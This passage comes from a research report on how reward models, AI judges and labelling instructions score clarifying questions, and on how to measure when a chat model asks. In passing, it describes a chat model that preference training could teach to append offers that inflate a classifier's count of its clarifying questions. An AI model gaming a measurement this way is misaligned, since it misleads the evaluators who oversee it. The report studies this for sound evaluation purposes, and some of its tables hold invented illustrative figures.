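- "What is each player's contract worth?" asks the user for what the user wanted to know.
- "Which team do you support?" is irrelevant.

If a reward model scores these as highly as "Do you mean soccer or American football?", its scores don't reflect how useful the question is, and a positive D could just mean that it rewards question marks after vague prompts.

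A finer measure comes from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which values a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. On a logarithmic scale,

gain = ln P(correct answer after the reply) − ln P(correct answer before it)

A reply that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9 has a gain of 0.81, and a reply about the user's favourite team has a gain of about 0. The paper calculates these probabilities with a frozen model, so the measure doesn't drift as the chat model trains. An auditor could write several questions for each ambiguous prompt and check whether the reward rises with the gain.

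An experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi gives indirect evidence of how well an existing reward model ranks clarifying questions. They generated six questions per prompt and ranked them with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which was trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They then trained three chat models on the rankings with DPO and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the models' answers after clarification matched what different users wanted. Training on the reward model's rankings changed the scores by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points compared with fine-tuning alone. Training on rankings based on whether the same questions led to the right answer changed them by +6.9, +5.0 and +5.1.

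Starling did somewhat better on the ambiguous prompts alone, with gains of 4.1, 0.2 and 2.1 points. Its scores apparently carried some information about which questions were useful, but much less than simulating the conversation did. Starling only ranked questions against one another, so the experiment can't show whether it would have scored them below an answer.

Penalties on bad questions can also discourage good ones. Suppose a good question scores 1 point more than a guess and a bad one scores 3 points less. Asking then raises a chat model's average score only if more than 75% of its questions are good. A model whose questions are good 70% of the time would lose an average of 0.2 points per question, so it would learn to guess. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) warns of this bias towards making assumptions. Its scoring penalises irrelevant questions lightly at the start of a conversation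 and more heavily as the user reveals more.

### What researchers have tested so far

There is little direct evidence of how general-purpose reward models score clarifying questions. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have run the four-cell test on one. Su and Cardie argue that training hides models' awareness of ambiguity because labellers' ratings don't reward showing it, but they tested chat models, not reward models. Much of the other 2026 work develops new rewards that favour asking.

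In Zhao and colleagues' reward, an AI judge gives −2.0 for answering before the last turn, −0.8 for a question that targets none of the missing details, 0.8 for one that targets some of them and 1.0 for one that covers them all. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0 and another question earns −2.0. The design shows that an AI judge can reward clarification when instructed to, but not how a judge with ordinary instructions behaves. It would also wrongly penalise an immediate correct answer to a clear prompt.

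The closest evidence on ordinary reward models and judges is about prompts where people disagree over which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of responses. Labellers disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four labellers per pair) and 24% in HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five labellers per pair). These figures exclude disagreements where everyone had at most a slight preference.

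The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, often assigning more than one. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, or about 8% and 5% of all pairs. Differences in length contributed to more of the disagreements, at 38% and 44%.

The category covers pairs in which both responses address valid but different interpretations of the prompt, so these percentages don't measure how often a clarifying question competed with an answer. In one example, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Labellers who disagree about this pair are disagreeing about what the user wanted, and neither response asked a clarifying question.

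Disagreement like this still matters for a reward model because it suggests that no single answer would satisfy everyone, so ideally the model would give the two responses similar rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored the two responses almost as far apart when people disagreed as when they agreed. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where people agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they disagreed strongly, and 0.86 where most people called the pair a tie.

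The researchers also tried using small reward gaps to identify pairs on which people strongly disagreed. The AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for all the ordinary reward models they tested, which is slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice didn't help.

Reward models that predict a range of scores did better. One version, which predicts an average and a variance for each response, had an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences no less accurately. An auditor could use such a model to find prompts on which users may want different things, but someone would still have to read the flagged prompts, because on many of them people merely disagree about length.

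### How AI judges treat clarifying responses

The four-cell test also works for an AI judge, with grades or win rates in place of rewards, but the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge in *TIPS* (2026) labels a clarifying response to an underspecified question "acceptable" and a direct answer that ignores the problem "unacceptable". *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its judge to also accept an answer that covers several possibilities. These judges can check whether a chat model follows a chosen policy, but they can't reveal an unprompted bias against questions because their instructions already specify which response should win.

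Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested judges that were given general instructions. A judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chat models' responses, was no more likely to call a tie when people were divided. It picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and in 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 65.0%.

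The researchers then looked at underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply fulfil. They took responses from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B that CocoNot's evaluation had accepted as appropriate. GPT-4o identified which of these covered several readings of the prompt and which only asked for clarification. An AI judge then scored each response out of 10. Responses covering several readings averaged 8.48, compared with 6.94 for those that only asked for clarification.

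A gap of 1.54 points is large for two strategies that CocoNot treats as equally acceptable, but it is weaker evidence of a penalty on asking. The comparison has no direct guesses and no clear prompts, so it can't fill in the four cells. A judge might score a guess at 5, which would mean it favours asking over guessing. The comparison also doesn't control for length or formatting, and an answer that covers several readings is likely to be longer and more structured. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured structured formatting more than people did on the same MultiPref pairs, with a strength of 0.29 compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for people.

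The way GPT-4o sorted the responses may also have affected the comparison. In its instructions, the category for clarifying responses was called "Refusal" and was described as the assistant being unable to completely fulfil the request and asking for more detail. Some responses in that category may have sounded like refusals, which would lower their scores even if the judge didn't penalize questions.

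The same paper found a few cases in which a benchmark more directly penalised asking for clarification. WildBench takes its prompts from real conversations and uses an AI judge to score the responses. The researchers used one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, and eight of these were underspecified. In six of the eight, one chat model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of those six.

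Five losses out of six could be due to chance, since a judge that chose at random would produce at least that many about 11% of the time. The prompts were also chosen for being divisive, so they don't show how WildBench scores clarifying questions in general.

The published example is less clear-cut than the count. A user wanted three natural Spanish translations of an odd and suggestive English phrase. GPT-4 Turbo noted that the phrase was ambiguous, offered three translations for different contexts and scored 8. Gemini 1.5 warned that a direct translation might be nonsensical or offensive, asked what the phrase was supposed to mean and scored 2. Since GPT-4 Turbo also acknowledged the ambiguity and Gemini added a warning, the judge may have been penalising a partial refusal. WildBench's judge always preferred compliance on the 21 prompts where some models complied and others refused.

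Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would keep models from losing unfairly when they ask clarifying questions, but it would also remove many of the prompts on which asking is useful. On a benchmark with no underspecified prompts, asking can only count against a model. Keeping those prompts and scoring them separately seems better.

### When an answer to every reading is better

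The judge that gave 8.48 to answers covering several readings may have been right. Suppose that asking a clarifying question lowers the value of the answer by 0.1, as in the earlier football example, and that each additional reading in the response lowers it by 0.02. Covering n readings then lowers the value by 0.02 × (n − 1), which is less than 0.1 for up to five readings. The average ambiguous question in AmbigQA has 4.3 readings, so on short factual questions a judge would often be right to prefer the answer that covers them all.

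This works much less well for requests that lack information. Malaviya and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a five-day itinerary for Switzerland. They list three possible budgets, four kinds of activity and four kinds of travelling companion, which makes 48 combinations, too many to write an itinerary for each. The assistant could write one for a typical traveller and offer to change it, or it could ask about the budget first. Either might be better, depending on how long the itinerary is and how easily the user can correct it.

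*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to choose between answering directly, asking a clarifying question and giving an answer that covers several interpretations. The choice depends on explicit, adjustable penalties, including one for each word. When the per-word penalty is high, the total penalty can exceed the reward for a correct response.

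To find out whether a judge's preference serves users, researchers would need to follow each conversation to its end. They would write four first responses to each prompt: a direct guess, a question, a provisional answer with a question, and an answer covering several readings. Users with a known intention would continue from each response until they had what they needed. The researchers would then compare the final results with the scores the judge or reward model gave the first responses. If the judge scored questions below answers that covered several readings, but the questions led to better results even after accounting for the extra time and effort, the penalty would be a mistake.

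Simulated users make this practical. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays a user who knows what the request meant. It decides whether the assistant's answer matches that meaning and, if not, sends a one-sentence correction that doesn't reveal the answer. This makes the comparison fairer, because an assistant that guesses wrong also gets a second chance. It would be harder to simulate a real user who accepts a wrong answer without noticing, which is the case where a clarifying question is most valuable.

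Telling the judge what the user meant would solve only part of the problem. When Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators extra context about the user, such as a traveller's budget, agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. In some cases the context also reversed which of two chat models ranked higher. A judge told that the user meant American football will mark down an answer about Ronaldo, but its input still won't include what the assistant would have said after a clarifying question.

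Before seeing the results, the researchers would also have to set how much to deduct from the score for each turn and each word. Otherwise, they could choose deductions that made either asking or answering look better. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 often identified what the user wanted but earned much lower rewards after the benchmark's deductions, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned high rewards with few deductions.

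## How labelling instructions and procedures change the preference

A developer writes the labelling instructions, picks the responses to compare, decides how much of the conversation labellers see and sets a rule for ties. Any of these choices can produce a penalty on clarifying questions, even among labellers who have nothing against them. The remedy depends on which choice caused the penalty. For example, rewriting the instructions won't help if none of the responses contains a clarifying question.

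### What developers told labellers about questions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an extract from OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT. The extract lists asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is "too confusing". The same list credits a response for answering the question a user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". Both rules are sensible, but they can favour different responses to an unclear request. A labeller who thinks the user's meaning is easy to guess will reward a response that guesses it over one that asks.

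The list includes a rule that covers the football request: "football" shouldn't mean American football, an example of sensitivity to an international audience. A labeller who followed this rule would mark down the answer about Joe Burrow, accept the one about Cristiano Ronaldo and see little point in asking which sport the user meant. An audit would then find a penalty on the clarifying question, caused by the instructions rather than by any dislike of being asked.

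However, this extract comes from the final evaluations, and OpenAI changed its instructions during the project. Labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, while the evaluators put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The extract is therefore only indirect evidence of what shaped InstructGPT's reward model.

One instruction from the training stage may have mattered more. Labellers had to infer the user's intention as well as they could and skip any prompt where the task was very unclear. This removed the prompts on which a clarifying question would most obviously have been preferred. Labellers still marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, or about 2,600 if that share holds for all 33,000 prompts.

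Anthropic gave the HH-RLHF labellers fuller guidance, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) quotes in part. Labellers had to consider whether a response was a reasonable attempt to help directly or to "elicit information that will make it easier for the AI to help me later". This comes close to judging a question by its effect on later responses. But Anthropic also warned that someone with a practical request wants a concise response without irrelevant questions.

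In the guidance's example, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog wants to know how to introduce them. One response is "They sound like really cute pets! Can you describe them in more detail?" Anthropic calls this friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need a description to start helping. This is the only example response in the published extracts that asks a question. Labellers who remembered the example better than the principle might have become too suspicious of questions in general.

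HH-RLHF labellers slightly favoured direct advice over clarifying questions, by 7 percentage points in Movva and colleagues' analysis. They may have ignored the guidance, or they may have followed it and rejected many questions like the one about cute pets. It's also unclear how many read the guidance closely, because the detailed version was on a separate linked page and Bai and colleagues largely let labellers use their own intuitions about what was helpful.

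About 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF come from a different task, in which workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response. The developers reversed that choice for training, so a question that challenges a harmful request could be the preferred response in the training data, whether or not it clarifies anything. Auditors should analyse these comparisons separately from the rest.

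### What developers told labellers about uncertainty

Both companies gave labellers separate guidance on hedges. OpenAI's example is a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good response corrects the false premise instead of replying "It's not totally clear". This penalty on a hedge is deliberate and justified, because there is no real doubt about the fact.

Anthropic told labellers to reward an assistant for being "appropriately humble", especially on important or sensitive questions. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. Answering $317 is "a terrible response", because the assistant can't know the price. In the best response, the assistant says it has no live information and estimates a few hundred dollars. Saying only "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" is good but less helpful. Labellers who followed this example would prefer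 a hedged answer to a refusal.

In the labels, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected did 14 percentage points worse than direct, specific ones. The guidance could account for some of this, because the feature includes responses that give no answer. But labellers didn't follow all of the guidance. Anthropic warned them that the assistant often invented websites and told them to view any link with great suspicion, yet Bai and colleagues report that labellers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. An instruction to reward deserved hedges is probably even harder to enforce, because judging whether a hedge is deserved can take much longer than the few seconds needed to check a link.

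### Published rules on when to ask

Developers also publish general rules for how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). By default, according to the text quoted in Virtualization Review (2024), the assistant should ask instead of guessing when a request in a live conversation is "markedly unclear". If the developer has marked the setting as non-interactive, the assistant should normally not ask, since there may be nobody to reply.

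To apply this rule, a labeller has to know which setting the response is for. InstructGPT's labellers couldn't see the context in which a response would appear. A labeller who imagines a live chat and one who imagines an automated program could follow the same rule and choose differently.

The rule also depends on how unclear the request is, without considering the consequences of a wrong guess. In the earlier football example, 60% of users meant soccer, and a question was worth the extra turn. Many labellers wouldn't call that request "markedly unclear", because only one sport would occur to them. The rule can also favour an unnecessary question. A vague request for a birthday message is very unclear, but the user can read and correct a generic message with almost no effort.

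It is harder to establish how such rules affect training. In his blog post *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, Willison (2024) described the Model Spec as guidelines for training on human feedback that might later be used in training directly. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* described it as a draft that combined documentation already in use with newer work and that the company expected to change. The 2024 wording is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI trains its models in 2026.

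Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025). When an AI judge uses principles like these to label preference pairs, they serve as its labelling instructions, so changing one sentence about clarifying questions could change thousands of labels. But we can't infer how much any one rule changes the ask rate just from knowing that a developer trains on the document containing it.

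### The responses on offer

Labellers can only choose among the responses they are shown. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but generated the responses differently. PRISM sampled each response independently from one of 21 models, at a setting that makes the output more varied. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with "diverse values".

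PRISM and Community Alignment measured different preferences. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. On abortion, for example, one response might give information while the other declined to. Community Alignment's responses had a fairly consistent style and differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

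Movva's team thinks the way the responses were sampled is the likely cause of this. The annotators' tastes can't explain it, because the team found the features from the responses alone, without the labels. The prompts might explain some of it, since annotators wrote their own and those in PRISM often chose contentious subjects.

A developer could add a perfect rule about ambiguous requests without changing any labels, because labellers may never compare a clarifying question with a direct answer. Suppose each response to an ambiguous prompt has a 5% chance of asking a question. If the developer samples two responses per prompt, exactly one will ask in only 9.5% of cases. With four responses, at least one will ask and at least one won't in 18.5% of cases. Prompting the model to write one question and one direct answer would provide the comparison every time, and the developer can check that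 it is there before paying for any labels.

The number of responses ranked together also affects how much one judgement counts. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. A clarifying question ranked last of nine would lose eight pairs because of a single decision. An auditor who treated these as eight independent votes would be far too confident about the size of the penalty.

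### The turns a labeller sees

In HH-RLHF, the labeller was also the user. Workers wrote a message, chose between two responses and continued the conversation from their choice. They knew what they had meant, unlike someone who labels a stranger's prompt. But when one response was a clarifying question, they still had to choose before seeing what it would lead to.

Choosing a question could also mean more work, because the worker then had to supply the missing information. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged quicker conversations. In a typical week, these workers provided 80–85% of the comparisons from the company's main group of labellers. This gave them an incentive to avoid questions, though nobody has shown that they did so. A label can reflect the burden of an extra turn on a paid worker, which may be quite different from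 the burden on a user.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that labellers reply to the clarifying question and see the assistant's answer before judging whether the conversation gave them what they wanted. The researchers tested this with simulated users, on questions that real people had typed into Google. Human annotators had supplied one or more correct answers to each question, and each answer stood for a user who had that answer in mind.

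For every question, a model generated six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model simulated the users and replied to each clarifying question, and a third used the reply to produce a final answer. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score was the share it satisfied immediately. The higher-scoring response became the preferred one, and ties went to the direct answer.

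If one user means soccer and another means American football, answering "Cristiano Ronaldo" satisfies only one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly, so the question wins. If the model still gets the American football answer wrong after the reply, the question also scores 0.5, and the direct answer wins the tie. The labels therefore reward a question only if the model can use the reply.

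The researchers used these labels to train three models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer, and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table compares each model before and after this preference training. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the final answers matched those the different users expected.

| Base model | Ask rate before | Ask rate after | Score before | Score after | Score of a model that always asks |
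|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 | 33.9 |

All three models asked more questions after training, although every tie had gone to the direct answer. Preference training evidently doesn't have to discourage questions. The three models' scores rose by 3.0, 0.9 and 4.3 points, less than the 5.0 to 6.9 points gained by the models that always asked.

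The models became only slightly better at choosing when to ask. Their choices matched human judgements of whether a question was ambiguous about 54% of the time, compared with 51–52% for a system that asked equally often but at random. Zhang's team preferred a different test, which counts answering directly as correct only if the question is unambiguous and the model's direct answer is right. On that test, the models beat random choice by 3.6 to 6.5 percentage points.

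The simulated users probably make asking look more valuable than it is. On unambiguous questions, the Llama 2 model that always asked scored 38.3, compared with 25.4 for one that always answered directly. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help even when a request is clear. But the simulated users already knew the answers they wanted, so their replies could contain hints. In one training example about who wrote "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da", the clarifying question is whether the user means the primary composer or the co-writer. A simulated user who expects "John Lennon" replies "co-writer", but a real person who wanted to know the answer would not know which to choose. During testing, the researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but this would not remove hints like "co-writer".

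It is also hard to attribute the improvement to later turns alone. Starling, the existing reward model in the comparison, ranked the clarifying questions without access to either the replies or the users' expected answers. Another version of the experiment used the later turns and scored each question by the probability the model assigned to each expected answer after the reply. This added 1.3 points for Llama 2, less than the 2.4 from Starling's rankings, but it did better than Starling for the other two models, adding 4.4 and 2.7 points. So it matters how a labeller scores the outcome, as well as whether the labeller sees it.

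The experiment also doesn't measure how much ordinary labelling discourages questions, because every model that could choose between asking and answering was trained on the new labels. To measure the effect of showing labellers the later turns, researchers would have to train a second set of these models on the same responses, with labels from people or models that saw only the first turn.

### Who wins a tie

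Labellers will often find a question and a direct answer about equally good, so the rule for ties can have a large effect. Suppose they compare 100 pairs and prefer the direct answer in 30, the question in 20, and neither in the other 50.

| Rule for the 50 ties | Wins for the direct answer | Penalty on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win to each response | 55% | 0.20 |
| Leave them out | 60% | 0.41 |
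| Direct answer wins | 80% | 1.39 |
| Question wins | 30% | −0.85 |

The labellers' opinions are the same in every row, but the result ranges from a penalty of 1.39 to an advantage of 0.85. Leaving out the ties, which seems neutral, gives twice the penalty of splitting them, because it discards all the evidence that the two responses were equally good.

OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labellers to record ties, then dropped the ties from the data. HH-RLHF's interface had no tie button, but Anthropic told labellers to choose a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, and left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences. UltraFeedback's developers started from ratings and, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, so responses with the same rating were never paired. All three methods discard near-ties,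 and training on the remaining pairs will tend to exaggerate a mild preference for direct answers.

Zhang and colleagues' rule suits their procedure, although it looks the harshest. In their experiment, a tie means that the question and the direct answer satisfied the same share of users. The direct answer is better in that case because the question took an extra turn. The rule would be much less fair if labellers saw only the first turn, because a tie would then mean only that the two responses made an equally good first impression.

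A developer can record ties during labelling and apply a rule for handling them afterwards. An auditor can then recalculate the penalty under each possible rule without collecting new labels.

### Why confident wording can mislead labellers

Labellers can follow an instruction to reward honest uncertainty only if they can tell when an answer deserves that reward. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that the wording of an answer affects this judgement. They used hidden instructions to make language models sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses for quality, another marked their errors and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error.

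Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A labeller trying to reward accuracy could still penalise a hesitant answer, because the hesitation made it seem less accurate.

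Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. This is weaker evidence of a penalty on hedges, because the hidden instructions changed much more than the wording. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious response deserved a low rating because it included a disclaimer about not knowing much about sloe gin and gave instructions for ordinary gin instead. Refusals also made up 24% of cautious responses, compared with 3.5% of ordinary ones, although the researchers excluded refusals when they compared error counts.

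Having labellers rate accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately may not remove the penalty on clarifying questions. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt. If a clarifying question annoys labellers, they may give it lower ratings on every quality.

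The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators could partly correct these errors, but they didn't test this. Their results suggest that training labellers to tolerate hedges more would not be enough, because those who can't spot mistakes will also reward undeserved hedges. It would probably help more to give labellers a checked answer, or to have them judge the claim before they see how confidently the response states it.

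Labellers need different training for clarifying questions, because these usually make no factual claim to check. In Hosking's study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other type of error. Labellers who see a clarifying question as a failure to answer might penalise it in the same way. Their training should therefore include examples that pair a useful question with a refusal, and others that pair one with a pointless question.

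### Testing the effect of an instruction

Comparing InstructGPT with HH-RLHF can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the prompts, responses, labellers and rules for ties also differed. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions and interfaces affect the labels and the finished model. Lambert still describes the effect of small interface changes as not well studied, and notes that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

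To isolate the effect of the instruction's wording, an experimenter would give every labeller the same pairs of responses and randomly assign each labeller one version of the instruction. Each pair would contain a clarifying question and a direct answer. Half the prompts would be ambiguous enough to warrant the question and half would be clear, and the experimenter would have to decide which were which before seeing any labels. The pay, the number of turns shown and the rule for ties would be the same for every labeller.

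Three versions of the instruction would be informative:

- General: "Choose the more helpful response."
- Conditional: "Prefer a question if the request has several likely meanings that need different answers. Otherwise, prefer the answer."
- Favourable: "Give credit to responses that ask clarifying questions."

Suppose 30 labellers take part, ten for each version. Each judges 20 ambiguous and 20 clear prompts, which gives 200 labels for every combination of wording and prompt type. These are invented results:

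| Instruction | Question wins on ambiguous prompts | Question wins on clear prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General | 72 of 200 (36%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Conditional | 124 of 200 (62%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Favourable | 128 of 200 (64%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |

The conditional wording raises the clarifying question's win rate by 26 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and by 2 points on clear ones. On ambiguous prompts, it turns a reward penalty of 0.58 into an advantage of 0.49. The favourable wording has nearly the same effect on ambiguous prompts, but it also raises the win rate on clear prompts by 28 points. An experiment with only ambiguous prompts would make the two wordings look equally good, although the favourable one would teach a model to ask many pointless questions.

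The statistical analysis has to allow for differences between labellers. If all 200 labels were independent, the 26-point effect would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. But some people dislike questions more than others, and each person contributes 20 labels of each type. If the correlation between two labels from the same person is 0.1, the margin grows to about 16 points. The 26-point effect would still be distinguishable from zero, but a 10-point effect would not. Adding labellers would narrow the margin more than collecting extra labels from the same people.

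Each labeller should see only one version of the instruction. Hosking and colleagues found evidence of priming, where what people see earlier affects their later judgements, and labellers can't easily forget the favourable wording once they have read it. Longer instructions may also make people take the task more seriously. To check for this, a fourth group could receive a rule as long as the conditional one but on an irrelevant topic, such as spelling.

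The same design can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the turns shown. Half the labellers in each group would see only the first response, and the other half would also see a reply to it and the assistant's final answer. If the conditional wording helped only when labellers saw the later turns, rewriting the instructions for an ordinary single-turn dataset would achieve little.

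With an AI judge, the experiment is cheaper and simpler, because the same judge can label every pair under every wording without remembering the earlier wordings. The experimenter should write several paraphrases of each instruction, in case the judge reacts to a particular phrase. They should also vary the order of the two responses, since a judge may favour whichever comes first. The results would apply only to that judge, so a developer who uses human labellers would still have to test the wording on people.

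## Measuring whether a model asks when it should

If a chat model's ask rate falls from 10% to 5%, the model may have stopped asking questions that users needed or stopped asking pointless ones. To tell which happened, evaluators have to measure the ask rate, like the penalty itself, separately on prompts that warrant a question and prompts that don't.

### Two models with the same ask rate

Suppose an auditor tests two models on 200 prompts. Half are ambiguous and warrant a question, like the football request, and half are clear, like the version about the NFL. Each model asks a clarifying question on 80 prompts, an ask rate of 40%. Model A asks on 70 of the ambiguous prompts and 10 of the clear ones, while Model B asks on 40 of each. The table adds two simple policies for comparison.

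| Policy | Ask rate, ambiguous prompts | Ask rate, clear prompts | Decision accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 10% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0.100 |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.025 |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.150 |

Decision accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model makes the right choice between asking and answering. If v is the share of prompts that warrant a question,

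accuracy = v × (ask rate on ambiguous prompts) + (1 − v) × (1 − ask rate on clear prompts)

The result depends on the share of prompts that are ambiguous. If that share were 90%, a model that always asked would score 90% and Model A would score 72%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of decisions agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

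Kappa here compares each model with a person who asks on every ambiguous prompt and no others. Model A agrees with this person on 80% of prompts. Asking on a random 40% of prompts would give 50% agreement, so Model A's kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.60. Model B agrees with the person no more often than random asking would.

Regret is the value a model loses compared with the best policy. In the earlier football example, a question was worth 0.9 on either prompt, while a guess was worth 0.6 on the ambiguous prompt and 0.95 on the clear one. A missed question therefore loses 0.3, and an unnecessary one loses 0.05. Model A misses 30% of the needed questions and asks 10% of the unneeded ones, so it loses an average of about 0.048 per prompt.

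By this measure, a policy of always asking beats Model A, even though the policy's decision accuracy is no better than chance. The ranking depends on the assumed penalty for an extra turn. If that penalty were 0.3 instead of 0.1, always asking would have a regret of 0.125 and Model A only 0.028. Any report of regret should therefore include the penalty and both ask rates.

### Comparing a model with people

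Shaikh and colleagues calculated kappa on recorded conversations between people. For each turn by the expert (a teacher, a persuader or an emotional supporter), they had GPT-3.5 write its own version from the conversation so far. In the emotional-support conversations, the human supporters asked a clarifying question in 3.05% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did. A prompt telling GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary raised its rate to 1.16%, but kappa fell from 0 to about −0.017, which the researchers describe as significantly worse than chance.

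That description makes the result sound worse than it is. The test covered about 1,100 turns, so people asked in about 34 of them and the model in about 13. Random timing would produce less than one match on average, and a kappa of −0.017 is roughly what zero matches would give. The result doesn't show that the model's questions were well timed, or that their timing was worse than random.

People also disagree with one another about when to ask. When pairs of therapists and counsellors independently continued 50 of these conversations, their kappa for clarifying questions was 0.48, though that figure is based on only four clarifying questions. A model with a low kappa against one person may therefore still be asking at some moments when another person would have asked.

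### Detecting clarifying questions

All these measurements require a way to recognise clarifying questions. In Shaikh's study, GPT-4 did this fairly well only when its prompt included examples. Without them, it often confused clarifying questions with follow-up questions.

Even a fairly good classifier can hide much of a decline. Suppose it finds 85% of clarifying questions and wrongly flags 2% of other responses. If 3% of a model's responses really contain a clarifying question, the classifier reports 4.5%. If training halves the true rate to 1.5%, it reports 3.2%, so a 50% fall looks like a 28% fall. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them:

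true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of questions found − false-alarm rate)

This works only if the auditor has the classifier's correct error rates for each model. Preference training might teach a model to end its answers with "Would you like more examples?" The classifier could mistake some of these offers for clarifying questions, so the measured ask rate could rise even as real clarification disappeared. The auditor should check a sample of responses from every model in the comparison by hand.

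*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a test of AI agents that carry out computer tasks, uses a stricter rule. A run counts as asking only if the agent explicitly asks the user, or whoever controls the agent, for information or permission it needs for the task. "Please specify the desired permission configuration" counts, although a search for question marks would miss it. Private reasoning, rhetorical questions, optional follow-ups and expressions of doubt without a request don't count. GPT-5.5 applied the rule to the records of each run, and the researchers audited its labels.

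Under this rule, stopping work doesn't count as asking. When the researchers removed the goal from the instructions, one combination of model and software left 112 runs unfinished without breaking any restrictions. The agent asked for information in 55 of these runs and simply failed to finish the other 57.

The rule is slightly broader than this report's definition of a clarifying question because it includes requests for approval. It also ignores timing, so an agent that asks for permission only after opening a confidential file gets the same label as one that asks first.

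### Agents with incomplete instructions

AM-Bench contains 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report. Each has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models from mid-2026 in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

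An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task without breaking any intended restrictions. Nobody replied to its questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask would usually fail. To allow for this, the researchers also estimated success in a second way. If an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task.

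| Problem with the instructions | Ask rate | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
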